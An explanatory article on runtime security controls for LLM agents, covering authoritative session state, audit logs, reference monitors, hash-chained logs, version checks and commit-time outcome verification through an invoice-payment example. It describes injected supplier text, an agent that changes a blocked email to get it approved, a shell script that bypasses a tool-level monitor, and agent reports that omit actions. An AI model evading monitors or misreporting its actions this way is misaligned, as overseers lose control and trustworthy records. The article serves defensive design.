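# Session state and audit logging as security controls in LLM agent runtimes

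## Agent runtimes, session state and audit logs

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools that let it read files, query databases, send messages or change business records. The model only produces text. A program called the runtime builds the text that the model reads, executes the tool calls it requests, stores whatever must last beyond the next call, and records what happened. Many authors call the runtime the harness, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines as all the code that executes between model calls. A session is one run of an agent on a task, from start to finish, including any pauses and restarts.

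Two security controls belong in the runtime. The first is session state that the agent cannot rewrite. It holds the facts the runtime uses to decide whether to carry out an action, such as a manager's approval of a payment. The second is an audit log, which lets someone who was not present later reconstruct the agent's actions and compare them with the rules. Both have to be in place before the agent acts. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditing, which is reconstructing and judging behaviour afterwards, from auditability, which means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do so. They point out that later analysis cannot add a field the system never captured.

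### One step of a run

In this constructed example, an accounts agent works at a firm that pays its suppliers by invoice. Its task in session S-2291 is to change invoice 4711 from pending to paid once a manager has approved it. The manager approves, and the firm's finance application stores the decision as approval A-118, valid only for that one change. The runtime stores its facts about the session in a state with a version number, which it raises whenever it makes a change durable. Just before the payment step, the state is at version 7. It shows that A-118 exists and is unused, and that invoice 4711 was pending when the runtime last queried the accounting system.

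The step begins with the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles a prompt from instructions, definitions of the available tools, and a list of earlier messages and tool results. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The accounts agent's prompt would contain the task, a description of a tool for changing an invoice's status, and the text of the invoice, including whatever the supplier wrote in the attached PDF. A model can respond with a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. In this case it requests the status tool with the arguments "4711" and "paid".

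The request is a proposal in structured text, and it has no effect on the invoice until the runtime accepts it. The runtime looks up A-118 in its own state, compares the arguments with the approved change, confirms that the invoice is still pending, and only then calls the accounting system. It stores the outcome as version 8 of the state, appends the accounting system's reply to the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before then.

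Some runtimes do not perform this check for every tool. Bolin's January 2026 description of Codex says that its sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers, which are outside programs that offer tools over a common protocol, have to enforce their own limits. An accounting system connected through MCP might receive whatever arguments the model produced, unless somebody had built the check.

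### The stores of a runtime

Information about session S-2291 is stored in several places. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four stores that an agent reads and writes. The working context is the text given to the model at a particular step. Session history is the full transcript of the run, which the runtime keeps outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds notes that carry over from one run to the next, such as a note that this supplier always invoices in euros. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the accounting system that holds invoice 4711.

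None of the four is a safe place for approval A-118. The agent can write to persistent memory and can change the environment. A rollback, which returns a run to an earlier point, cuts off the end of the session history. The runtime rewrites the working context when it grows too long. Codex, for example, replaces the list of items with a shorter one once the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) passes a threshold. Such compaction loses content. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. In their design, the runtime therefore keeps its control state (the approvals in force and the audit log) in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. The authoritative state is the set of facts in that store that the runtime uses to decide whether to act.

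*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts task ledgers, permissions and credentials, alongside memories, as state that persists beyond a single run, because any of them can authorize an action long after someone wrote it. A stored preference may set the default arguments of a tool call, and a cached credential may still give access to a system after the user meant that access to end. Across the 435 works the paper surveys, more research addresses accumulating and retrieving state than governing or revoking it.

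Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a commercial example of engineers merging stores and later separating them. The company first put the session record, the loop that calls the model and the sandbox for generated code in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code written by the model also ran next to access credentials. The later design keeps the record outside the loop, so a new process can read it after a crash and resume from the last event. A proxy fetches credentials from a vault that neither the sandbox nor the loop can reach. Anthropic calls the record "the session". Its *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, which means that programs can add entries but not alter earlier ones.

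### Transcript, trace and audit log

A transcript is the running text of a session: messages, tool calls and results in order. Suppose it contains the line "Approved by the manager, A-118". The finance application may have put the line there, but the supplier could write the same words into a PDF, and the model could produce them by mistake. If a runtime took permissions from the transcript, anyone whose text reaches the context could grant them. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore derives authorization only from trusted runtime state, such as a tool's registered destination and the active task's purpose. It does not accept model prose, retrieved documents or claims of authority inside proposed tool arguments as authorization.

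Even a truthful line does not show whether the approval is still available. Shah and Kathrotia cite work on agents that retry, delegate or resume after a crash, where a single user approval could lead to several executions. The remedy was to keep a count of executions in persistent state. For A-118, that count is zero in version 7, and the runtime must increment it when marking the invoice as paid.

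An agent's closing message is the weakest substitute for an audit log as evidence of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of executed tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. A message mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the message could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. Summaries are supposed to be short, so these omissions are not necessarily misleading. The study draws no conclusion about how often the messages were false, because its automatic judge failed when checked against hand coding.

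Developers use traces, which contain timed entries for model calls and tool calls, to find slow or broken steps, but an auditor needs more information. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If only the final email is on record, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the checker flagged 29.3% of the benign runs.

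An audit log, by contrast, is an ordered set of records, one per event, that an organization keeps as evidence. Runtime code, not the model, writes each record as the event occurs, and the fields depend on the questions an auditor will have to answer. Keeping every message the runtime saved is not enough to produce such a log, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows with SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or because of a rejected argument, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one vendor's model. The incomplete records look as orderly as the others. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

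### The reference monitor

The check before execution has a long-established model in computer security, the reference monitor, which is the component that decides whether a program may access a resource. The system must invoke it on every access, the programs it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. System calls are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. Software that only observes events can react only after they take effect, which may be too late for a payment.

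Whether a monitor meets the "on every access" condition depends on where it is placed. According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the point where the runtime dispatches tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares. If the accounts agent also had a shell tool and database credentials, it could write a script that updates the invoice table directly, and the check on the status tool would never run. *Kairos* instead places its monitor at the host's input and output, behind an isolation layer with no other channel.

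Verification is harder to achieve. *Kairos* assumes that the monitor is small and protected from tampering. *AgentBouncer* refers requests outside a prepared profile to an LLM, and nobody can verify an LLM the way they can verify a short program. *Agenra* (2026) comes closer to the classical requirement because its core checks are compiled from Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code, but users must still trust the compiler and the software underneath. The monitor also enforces only the rules that somebody installed, so proofs about the checker do not help if the firm never wrote a rule requiring approval for payments.

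### Hashes, signatures and what they protect

Cryptographic hashes, keyed hashes and digital signatures can help protect the log. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct different data with the same fingerprint. A keyed hash also takes a secret key as input, so only holders of the key can compute or check it, and anyone who can check it can also forge it. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone who has only the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one.

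If the record of the change to invoice 4711 names approval A-118 and someone later replaces this with A-119, the record no longer matches its hash. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so an edit in the middle breaks the links that follow. These methods protect integrity, which means that records have not changed since the runtime wrote them. Nian and colleagues grade this protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed.

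A log is complete if it contains every event of the stated kind. Hashing cannot show this, because an event that nobody recorded has no hash to check. It also cannot show that an entry is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding agent, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors have long separated these questions. An auditing standard distinguishes occurrence (recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is on record). Testing either from outside requires a second writer, a component that keeps its own record of the same actions and that neither the runtime nor its operator controls.

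### Who may be dishonest or faulty

Whether a control works depends on who might defeat it. In security analysis, a party is honest if it behaves as specified, so a component can become dishonest through a bug or a break-in as well as through bad intent.

The supplier who hides an instruction in a PDF is an author of injected content, which *Agenra* assumes can influence which tools the agent calls, with which arguments and in what order. The agent may follow the instruction, misread the task or misreport what it did. *Agenra* aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The runtime may contain a fault like SWE-agent's, or an intruder may have altered it. The operator, the organization that runs the agent, usually controls the disks that store the log and may have reason to hide a mistaken payment.

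| Control | Still works if these are dishonest | Assumes to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative state, and checks of actions against it | Author of injected content; agent | Runtime; operator; whoever issues approvals |
| Hash-chained or signed log in the operator's hands | The same, and anyone who can edit entries but cannot rebuild the chain or sign | Runtime when it writes; operator |
| The same log, with a log checkpoint (a short cryptographic summary of the log at one moment) held by another party | Also the operator, for later changes to entries that the checkpoint covers | Runtime when it writes; holder of the checkpoint |
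| Comparison with a second writer's record | Also runtime and operator, for actions that reach the second writer | Second writer |

Shah and Kathrotia stay within the first two rows, since their threat model excludes a compromised runtime and an operator who can rewrite the store. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party. They assume this party may leave actions out of its records but never records an action that did not happen. The runs in which aider wrote a fabricated sentence show that the second part of this assumption can fail.

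Runtime controls rely partly on systems outside the runtime. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the changes that execution produced with an approved outcome fixed beforehand, so the comparison is only as reliable as the application that set that outcome. If the finance application had attached A-118 to the wrong invoice, the runtime could check, commit and log the wrong payment even with every control working correctly.

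## Choosing what the runtime holds as authoritative state

The check on the status tool is reliable only if the runtime compares the request with correct facts. For each piece of information in a session, a developer has to decide whether it can stay in the working context or belongs in the authoritative state. It usually belongs in the authoritative state if a wrong value could let a forbidden action through. The use count for approval A-118 belongs there because a wrong count would let the agent reuse a spent approval. How the supplier likes to be addressed can stay in the working context, since the accounts agent would only send an awkward email if it misremembered.

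### An inventory of authoritative facts

Eight kinds of fact usually meet the test. In the table, the principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. A grant is a permission an authorization server has issued and recorded, while an approval is a decision about one specified action. A pinned constraint is a user's instruction that the runtime keeps word for word outside the prompt, because compaction may drop it from the prompt.

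| Fact | In session S-2291 | What a wrong value could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of principal and agent | Accounts department; accounts agent | An action under someone else's permissions |
| Grants and approvals, with use counts | A-118: one use allowed, none spent | An unapproved change, or a second use of one approval |
| Policy version | The payment rules now in force | An action that only an older rule allowed |
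| Plan revision | The current list of steps | A step the user has since withdrawn |
| Budgets | Limits on tool calls and money | Spending beyond the limit |
| Pinned user constraints | "Change no invoice except 4711" | A change to another invoice |
| Provenance labels | The PDF text comes from outside the firm | Supplier text treated as trusted input |
| Pending and finished operations | Status change not yet sent | The same change sent twice after a restart |

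*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a family's Thanksgiving plan in which a father lands in Boston and collects the grandmother on his way home. His flight is late, so an LLM agent reschedules the afternoon. The new schedule parses correctly but omits the grandmother's pickup. A runtime can detect the omission only if it holds the plan the family had already accepted and treats each commitment in it as standing until somebody cancels it.

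To enforce a budget, a runtime needs to record the money reserved for operations in progress as well as the total spent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes preflight checks from reservations. A preflight check rejects an operation that cannot fit the budget but sets nothing aside, so two operations running at once could both pass against the same remaining money. A reservation prevents this by holding back the operation's maximum cost before it starts and settling the difference afterwards.

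The test applies to how the runtime uses a piece of information, and that use can change. Ding and colleagues classify stored items partly by actionability, meaning whether an item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment. While the accounts agent uses its note of the supplier's bank details only to answer questions, a wrong digit leads only to a wrong answer. If the firm adds a payment tool that takes its default account number from the note, the same error could send money to the wrong account, so the note then belongs in authoritative state.

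### The model proposes and the runtime commits

The runtime must be the only writer of these facts to keep them correct. The model may propose a change to any of them, but only runtime code can commit it. Committing a change makes it durable, so that later steps rely on it and a crash cannot undo it. Chang and Geng built the Mnemosyne runtime on this rule, and it separates proposal, admission, append and view.

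A proposal identifies the record it would change, the operation, the earlier records it depends on and its assumptions. For example, the accounts agent proposes changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. This proposal depends on record A-118 and assumes that the invoice is still pending. The runtime treats any reasons the model attaches only as evidence.

A deterministic program decides whether to admit each proposal, so the same proposal against the same state always gets the same decision, whichever model or person made it. The program parses the proposal and checks its idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a client retries a request. It then reads the current state and applies declared constraints. These cover which transitions a record may make, whether the records a proposal depends on are still in effect, and whether its assumptions still match what the runtime has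 observed.

If the proposal passes, the runtime appends it to the history of committed changes. Within one database transaction, Mnemosyne locks the affected records, rechecks their versions and dependencies, adds the new entries, updates the view, and queues any call to an outside system, which it sends only after the commit. If the runtime refuses a proposal, it records the refusal and the reason, and leaves the state unchanged.

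Later admissions read the current view, which Mnemosyne calls StateView. The history contains everything the runtime has admitted, including changes it later reversed or replaced. Mnemosyne derives the view by replaying only the entries still in effect. If the manager withdrew A-118, the history would contain both the approval and the withdrawal, and the view would contain no usable approval.

Each part prevents a different failure:

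- If the model can write state directly, an approval it has hallucinated becomes a fact.
- Without admission, a well-formed but forbidden change commits.
- A runtime that keeps the view and discards the history may have the right current values, but nobody can replay how they came about.
- If admission reads the raw history instead of the view, it may accept the approval the manager withdrew.
- A store that does not enforce unique keys and all-or-nothing writes can commit the same payment twice after a retry.

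Chang and Geng tested these failures against deliberately permissive comparison systems. A system that let proposers validate their own proposals stopped none of 35 invalid ones, whereas Mnemosyne rejected all 35 and accepted the five valid ones. An unconstrained log committed 64 duplicate, stale or malformed writes, all of which Mnemosyne's storage path rejected. Since the comparison systems were built to fail in these ways, the results mainly show that Mnemosyne's gate works as designed in the tested cases. A pilot with live models is more informative about how often such a gate has to reject proposals. Four LLMs made 40 proposals in the middle of disrupted job-shop schedules, and the gate rejected 16 of them.

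The central guarantee has a short proof by induction. The history starts empty or with trusted entries. Only admission can extend it, and admission accepts only changes that satisfy the constraints, so if the first *k* entries satisfy them, entry *k* + 1 does too. The proof doesn't depend on the model's competence or honesty, but it does require that no code path bypasses the gate. Chang and Geng support this assumption with the program's structure and regression tests but have not proved it for their Python code. As with any reference monitor, a hazard the constraints omit still gets through.

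### Refusing a proposal made against an old state

The state may change between the time the model reads it and the time its proposal arrives. The usual remedy is a version number combined with compare-and-set (or compare-and-swap). The proposal includes the number of the version it is based on, and the store writes the change only if that version is still current. The store does the comparison and the write as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two processes could both confirm that version 7 is current before either writes version 8.

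Suppose the accounts agent's request arrives as proposal P-31. The process handling it is slow to respond, so the runtime starts a second process, which submits the same request as P-32. Both proposals refer to version 7.

| | Before | After P-31 | After P-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State version | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Invoice 4711, last known status | Pending | Paid | Paid |
| Uses of A-118 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
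| Status change | Not started | Finished | Finished |
| Verdict | | Accepted | Refused: names version 7, current version is 8 |

If P-32 had named version 8, it would have passed the version comparison but failed the use-count check. A current version shows only that the proposer worked from fresh information. The table treats the call to the accounting system and the commit as one step, but a crash can occur between them, so the inventory includes pending operations.

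The example uses one version number for the whole session. This is easy to reason about, but any durable change, such as a deduction from the tool-call budget, makes every outstanding proposal stale and may require another model call. Mnemosyne numbers each record separately, so unrelated changes do not interfere with each other, but the version comparison can miss a rule that spans several records.

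*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. If each agent's spending has its own record and version number, both compare-and-set operations succeed and the system spends $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew. Sterling's design prevents it by sending every proposal to one component that sees the whole state and alone can change it. In Mnemosyne, each proposal declares a conflict scope, the set of things it might contend for, and the runtime handles overlapping scopes one at a time or refuses one of them. Chang and Geng ran 80 concurrent proposals against a shared capacity. A weakly locked baseline committed 68, including 36 invalid ones, while Mnemosyne committed only the 32 valid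 ones. Mnemosyne's guarantee holds only if the declared scopes cover every relevant conflict, so whoever defines the records has to know that the two agents draw on the same money.

Version numbers also cover only what the runtime stores. If a colleague manually marks invoice 4711 as paid in the accounting system, the session remains at version 7. Agent libOS handles the same problem for Git repositories with a token that summarizes the repository's state, including branches, configuration and working files. An agent obtains the token by reading the repository and must supply it with any change. The runtime locks the repository and compares the token again immediately before acting.

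Where the outside system offers no such token, the runtime can give each observation an expiry time. The order of the checks then matters. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database failover that needs a measurement valid for five seconds and another check that takes six. If the measurement comes first, it expires before the other check ends. He and Yu's scheduler therefore places short-lived observations last. In simulated workloads, it cut the number of plans with stale evidence from 440 to 12 out of 1,200, though they have not tried it on a deployed system. The accounts runtime can apply the idea without a scheduler by querying the invoice's status last.

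### Three ways to store the state

Mnemosyne's append-only history with a derived view preserves the most information. A developer can rebuild the state as it stood before any past decision and make corrections by adding entries. Replay can also reveal corruption, because each entry records the state before and after its change, and neighbouring entries should match. After a crash, the runtime returns to the last clean restore point by appending entries that reverse later changes, starting with those that nothing else depends on.

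But the history keeps growing, and replaying it for every check would be slow, so Mnemosyne stores the view as a cache. A correction that touches several records must refresh the view of each one. Each entry also records its format version so that it remains readable after the software changes. In a test on a local SQLite database, admission checks lowered throughput by 5.2–6.6%. Growth in the history lowered it far more, even without the checks, from about 3,180 operations a second in runs of 1,000 operations to about 1,080 in runs of 5,000.

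A developer who wants something simpler can keep one database row per fact, overwrite it with each change, and periodically save a snapshot of all the rows. Reading the current value takes one lookup, and storage grows with the number of facts and snapshots instead of the number of changes. Ordinary databases already provide atomic writes and unique keys. By Chang and Geng's own assessment, a judgement about design rather than a measurement, a PostgreSQL-style database catches two of nine hazards unaided and misses three entirely, including the proposal based on outdated assumptions. An application can add a version column to catch some of those cases.

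Overwriting destroys the values between snapshots, so nobody can replay them. Worse, if the runtime takes a snapshot at version 7, marks the invoice as paid, crashes and restores the snapshot, A-118 is unused again although the money has gone. Use counts and revocations must therefore survive a restore. When Agent libOS forks a new process from a saved checkpoint, it drops permissions that are expired, revoked or limited to a certain number of uses.

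Agent libOS keeps its state in a record for each agent process, much as an operating system keeps one for each running program. The record holds the process's identity and status, its tools and memory, its permissions, the limits on what the current task may do, its budgets, the labels on its data, a message queue and its child processes. The runtime allows an operation only if the process is live, it has a matching permission and enough budget, the task's limits allow the operation, and policy or a person has approved it. None of these can substitute for another, so a manager's approval does not make up for a missing permission. Adding a tool to those the model can see grants no access to existing resources.

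This approach suits agents that start other agents, because a child process receives no more authority than its parent passes on. Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks and found that none of 119 effects was unauthorized. When Zhang switched off the step that reduces permissions at a fork, one unauthorized effect occurred. These numbers are small, and the scripts test only the runtime's checks, not a model's judgement.

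No single history rebuilds the whole process record, so recovery has to follow a fixed order. Agent libOS first settles what it can about unfinished calls to outside systems before discarding old reservations of permissions, because a call that provably never started may return its reservation. The ordinary contents of an agent's memory survive a restart only if a checkpoint or similar saved copy captured them. In Zhang's recovery tests, which reached 100,000 stored effects, the runtime reconciled all 1,000 that were pending, but the tests do not establish how quickly it recovers.

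An event history is the better choice for session S-2291. The session has few authoritative facts, and they change perhaps a dozen times, so the history takes little storage and is quick to replay. After a crash, replaying it also restores the record that the approval was used, so the approval can't be used again. A firm running many cooperating agents has more reason to accept the complexity of process records. It can also combine the designs, as Agent libOS does by overwriting some rows for current effects while appending to its audit history.

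### Open-ended tasks and constraints in ordinary language

Paying an invoice involves a few records and a few permitted transitions, but a research or programming agent may not know in advance which files, tools or steps it will need. A runtime that accepts only declared changes could stop such an agent from doing useful work. In Chang and Geng's pilot, for example, one model proposed a schedule repair that affected two steps, and the gate rejected it because the limit was one. The limit keeps repairs local, but the rejection doesn't show whether this repair was good.

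The usual reply is that only facts affecting the agent's authority need such treatment. The agent can revise its notes, hypotheses and draft steps freely, as long as it cannot alter its own permissions. Zhang's Agent libOS takes this approach. An agent may load new instructions, write its own tools and choose how to structure its task, but the runtime still checks each resulting operation. Twelve live runs, covering code maintenance, browsing, research and data analysis, all met their goals without a safety violation. The runs used one model configuration and a small fixed set of tasks, so they show that the separation can work, but not how often it interferes with the agent's work.

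The reply is weakest where a constraint exists only in natural language. Suppose the manager has told the accounts agent, "Don't pay anyone we're in a dispute with." This instruction clearly limits the agent's authority, and the runtime can store it where the agent cannot change it. But no deterministic check can establish whether an irritable exchange of emails amounts to a dispute.

A developer could translate the sentence into a rule, such as refusing payment when the finance application lists a dispute. The runtime would then enforce the rule, including any mistakes in the translation. Sterling's system also enforces badly specified rules, and he excludes them from its guarantees. A language model could judge the emails instead, but it would be prone to error. Agent libOS limits the damage from such errors by letting its optional classifier block an automatic approval or call for human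 review, but not supply a missing permission. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of the manager's time. If the classifier misses a dispute, the payment still goes through when every other check passes, unless the runtime asks the manager about each payment regardless of what the classifier finds.

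## Validating an action and committing the result

The checks before execution determine whether an action may start, but they can't determine what it will change. A call can therefore pass them, return success and still leave the firm's records wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe three such failures with an agent that marks an invoice as paid, and all three could happen in session S-2291.

In the first case, the firm blocks the supplier after the manager has approved the change. Approval A-118 is still unused and is for the right invoice, so a runtime that checks only those facts marks the invoice as paid.

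The second failure starts in the accounting system's database, which can contain triggers, programs that run automatically when a row changes. Suppose a trigger responds to the new status by inserting a notification for the supplier. The update returns success, and reading back the invoice shows "paid", but nobody approved the notification.

For the third, suppose the firm also lets the agent send the money through a remote payment service. The service receives the request, but its response gets lost. If the runtime retries, it may pay the supplier twice. If it assumes the payment went through and starts the next task, it may reconcile the accounts against a payment that never happened.

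The blocked supplier is an example of the gap between check and use, where the facts change after the runtime checks them but before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed agent products. In five, an approval still applied after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover the effect that the product executed. These failures occur in released software, although a collection of advisories can't show how often.

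Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority at the moment of commit. In the same indivisible step as the change, the service that applies it either validates a current justification for that exact effect or uses up a short-lived, single-use grant. Notifying the model is less dependable. In a test with five models whose prompt stated the authorization rule, timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized effects for three models and fewer for the other two.

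### Approved and observed outcomes

To detect the unapproved notification, the runtime has to compare what the action changed with what the application approved, because checking authority at commit does not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues built a runtime called EffectMatch to make this comparison.

The approved outcome *A* is a multiset of lasting changes that the approving party accepts for this execution. (A multiset is a collection that can contain the same item more than once, so two identical notifications count as two.) For the invoice it has one item:

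*A* = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid }

The observed outcome *E* is the multiset of lasting changes that the execution made, built from records kept by the backend, the system that carries out the change. With the trigger in place it has two:

*E* = { invoice 4711, status: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711 }

The application sets *A* before execution, based on the request, the current data and the business rules. The backend's observation interface supplies *E*. The agent supplies neither, because otherwise the comparison would only check the agent's account against itself.

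A profile chosen in advance sets the unit in which the runtime expresses both outcomes. A profile that counts operations per table can't distinguish two imports of 200 customers that differ in one name. A profile that compares values before and after the action can distinguish them, but it misses two writes that cancel each other out. The developer therefore has to decide which differences matter for each kind of action.

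The comparison is only meaningful if *E* is complete. Each profile declares an observation boundary, which covers the tables and other stored data that the runtime watches and the paths by which changes reach them. *E* is complete when it contains every change the execution made inside that boundary, in the right number and detail, and the runtime can attribute each one to this execution. A long list of records does not establish this. The runtime must also show that it observes or blocks every route by which the executing account could write or send anything. There are then three verdicts:

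- EXACT: *E* is complete and equals *A*.
- DIVERGED: *E* is complete and differs from *A*, as it does when the trigger adds a notification.
- INDETERMINATE: the runtime can't establish that *E* is complete, for example because the payment service's response is missing and nothing else settles whether it paid.

The third verdict prevents missing evidence from counting as a pass. A workflow may continue automatically only if the result is EXACT and the approval was still current.

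### From approval to saved decision

EffectMatch first binds the approval to one state and one execution by recording the approving source, the task's state revision, the plan revision, the policy, an expiry time and the transaction or request. If the finance application raises the state revision when it blocks the supplier, approval A-118 no longer matches and the runtime refuses the change. Like the session's version number, the binding does not detect changes stored elsewhere.

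The runtime then claims the approval in one atomic step. A second worker, or a retry, finds that the approval is already spent.

Before running the command, the runtime certifies the boundary by reading the database's live configuration over a separate trusted connection. This configuration includes the triggers, functions, permissions and extensions of the database, which is PostgreSQL in the main implementation. If the executing account can reach another database through an unregistered function, the runtime does not start the operation.

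Next, EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction and leaves the transaction open. The changes in a transaction take effect together when the program commits them, or not at all. Extra triggers on the registered tables record every write, including those caused by the application's own triggers. PostgreSQL can postpone some triggers until commit, so EffectMatch forces them to run before the comparison. Otherwise, the notification could appear just after it. EffectMatch also locks the registered tables from the first reading until the end so that no other process can alter the data being compared.

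In the invoice example, the comparison finds the notification. The verdict is DIVERGED, so the runtime rolls back both writes, leaving the invoice pending. If the outcomes had matched, the runtime would have issued a single-use permit for that held transaction. It would then have checked the configuration and the records again and committed the same transaction it had examined.

Finally, the runtime writes its decision to a journal. Schedulers, queue workers and recovery processes must read the journal before starting any dependent task and proceed only if it contains a confirmed exact completion. A rejection therefore still applies after the process that made it has exited. A missing entry also blocks dependent work until someone works out what happened.

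Many remote services can't hold a change open for inspection. If EffectMatch controls the only path to a service, and the service recognizes repeated requests, the runtime generates the request from *A*, so the agent can't add fields, and then reads back the result. If either condition fails, it can only restrict requests that pass through its own adapter and examine whatever evidence is available afterwards. In both cases, a verdict of DIVERGED stops later work but does not reverse the effect.

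### The tests of EffectMatch

Zhang and colleagues took 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks from a public benchmark and worked out the approved outcome of each from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. They then introduced faults by omitting a write, duplicating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. Duplicating a write changed the result in only three of the 12 tasks, so 39 combinations of task and fault produced a result that differed from the approved outcome. They ran each combination three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and committed all 36 clean ones. A simpler workflow, which discarded its changes whenever a tool reported an error, committed all 117 wrong results.

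A larger comparison of 206 business tasks used the saved results of earlier clean runs as targets. It therefore tests whether EffectMatch enforces a target it already has, not whether a firm could write one down beforehand. EffectMatch preserved all 618 clean runs and committed no wrong results. Direct execution committed 354 wrong results after omitted writes and 138 after duplicated ones. The error-triggered workflow withheld 21 correct results because the agent had encountered an error and recovered from it.

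The ablations, which removed one mechanism at a time, are more informative about the design. The full system rejected or blocked every fault in the table.

| Mechanism removed | Fault | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of *A* and *E* | Wrong results in 3 database and 12 business tasks | 27 and 117 wrong commits |
| Complete observation | An extra write missing from *E* | 20 commits with the extra write |
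| Check of who supplied *A* | A target from the wrong source | 20 accepted |
| Single use of the approval | Replay of a finished action | 20 duplicate effects |
| Saved divergence | A later worker asks to continue | 20 dependent actions ran |
| Tie between permit and checked result | "Cancelled" substituted for "paid" | 20 wrong results committed |
| Fresh configuration check | A database permission changed after the first check | 20 commits under the changed permission |

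Each count of 20 comes from repeating one constructed fault 20 times. The researchers chose the faults, wrote the adapters, and picked the 12 tasks because each request was clear enough for them to calculate the right answer. The tests establish that each mechanism stops the failure it was built for, but not how often hidden triggers or outdated approvals cause trouble in real firms, or for how many real actions anyone could specify *A* in advance.

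Checking added about 1 millisecond to a typical simulated task. In PostgreSQL, certifying the boundary raised the median time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

### The order of durable writes

The runtime and a remote payment service usually can't share one transaction, so a crash can happen between their writes. The order of the writes determines what the process that takes over can find out. The safe order is to record the intent, claim the action, perform it, and then record the result.

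| Last durable write before the crash | Situation | What the next process should do |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: the proposed payment, its idempotency key and the approval it needs | Nothing has happened outside the runtime, and the approval is unused | Check the current state again, then start over or drop the proposal |
| Claim: the approval now counts as used by this payment | The request may or may not have left | Ask the service about the key before sending anything |
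| Effect: the service makes the payment | The supplier has the money, but the runtime has no result | Ask the service about the key |
| Result: the outcome and the verdict | The runtime has a full account | Read the result, then continue or stop |

After a crash, the runtime's store contains a claimed approval and no result, whether or not the payment went through. The next process can find out only by querying the payment service.

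The WTB runtime in *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two writes. Before sending anything, it checks the approval, uses it up and stores a reservation containing the key and the request, all in one transaction. If the response is lost, WTB looks up the key at the receiver. If the receiver has already applied the request, WTB stores the existing receipt. If the receiver confirms that it has not applied the request, WTB checks the permissions again and resends the same request under the same key. If the receiver gives no clear answer, the reservation stays pending.

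EffectMatch is stricter. Once a process has claimed an approval, any retry needs a new one. This also applies to database changes. If the process crashes before commit, the database discards the change, but the approval still counts as used. The strict rule suits services that offer no reliable lookup. Where a lookup exists, WTB's rule is better because the manager doesn't have to approve the same payment twice and the receiver can still detect a duplicate.

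*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured what these steps contribute. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases, replayed them while injecting faults, and compared the runtime's records with separate ones kept at the target system. When Xu removed the runtime's ledger, which records reservations, requests in flight and completions, all 170 relevant trials produced an effect with no final ledger entry, compared with none under the full runtime. When Xu kept the ledger and the target's duplicate detection but switched off the post-crash lookup, no action ran twice, but the runtime could not establish whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials.

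Duplicate detection and recovery therefore need separate mechanisms. In the accounts example, a key can stop the second payment, but the reconciliation task still can't start until the runtime confirms that the first succeeded. EffectMatch shows that caution alone does not provide recovery. In 90 test runs, the process exited after saving the correct business result but before saving its decision. No later worker continued any of these runs, because the workers in that test did not reconstruct missing decisions.

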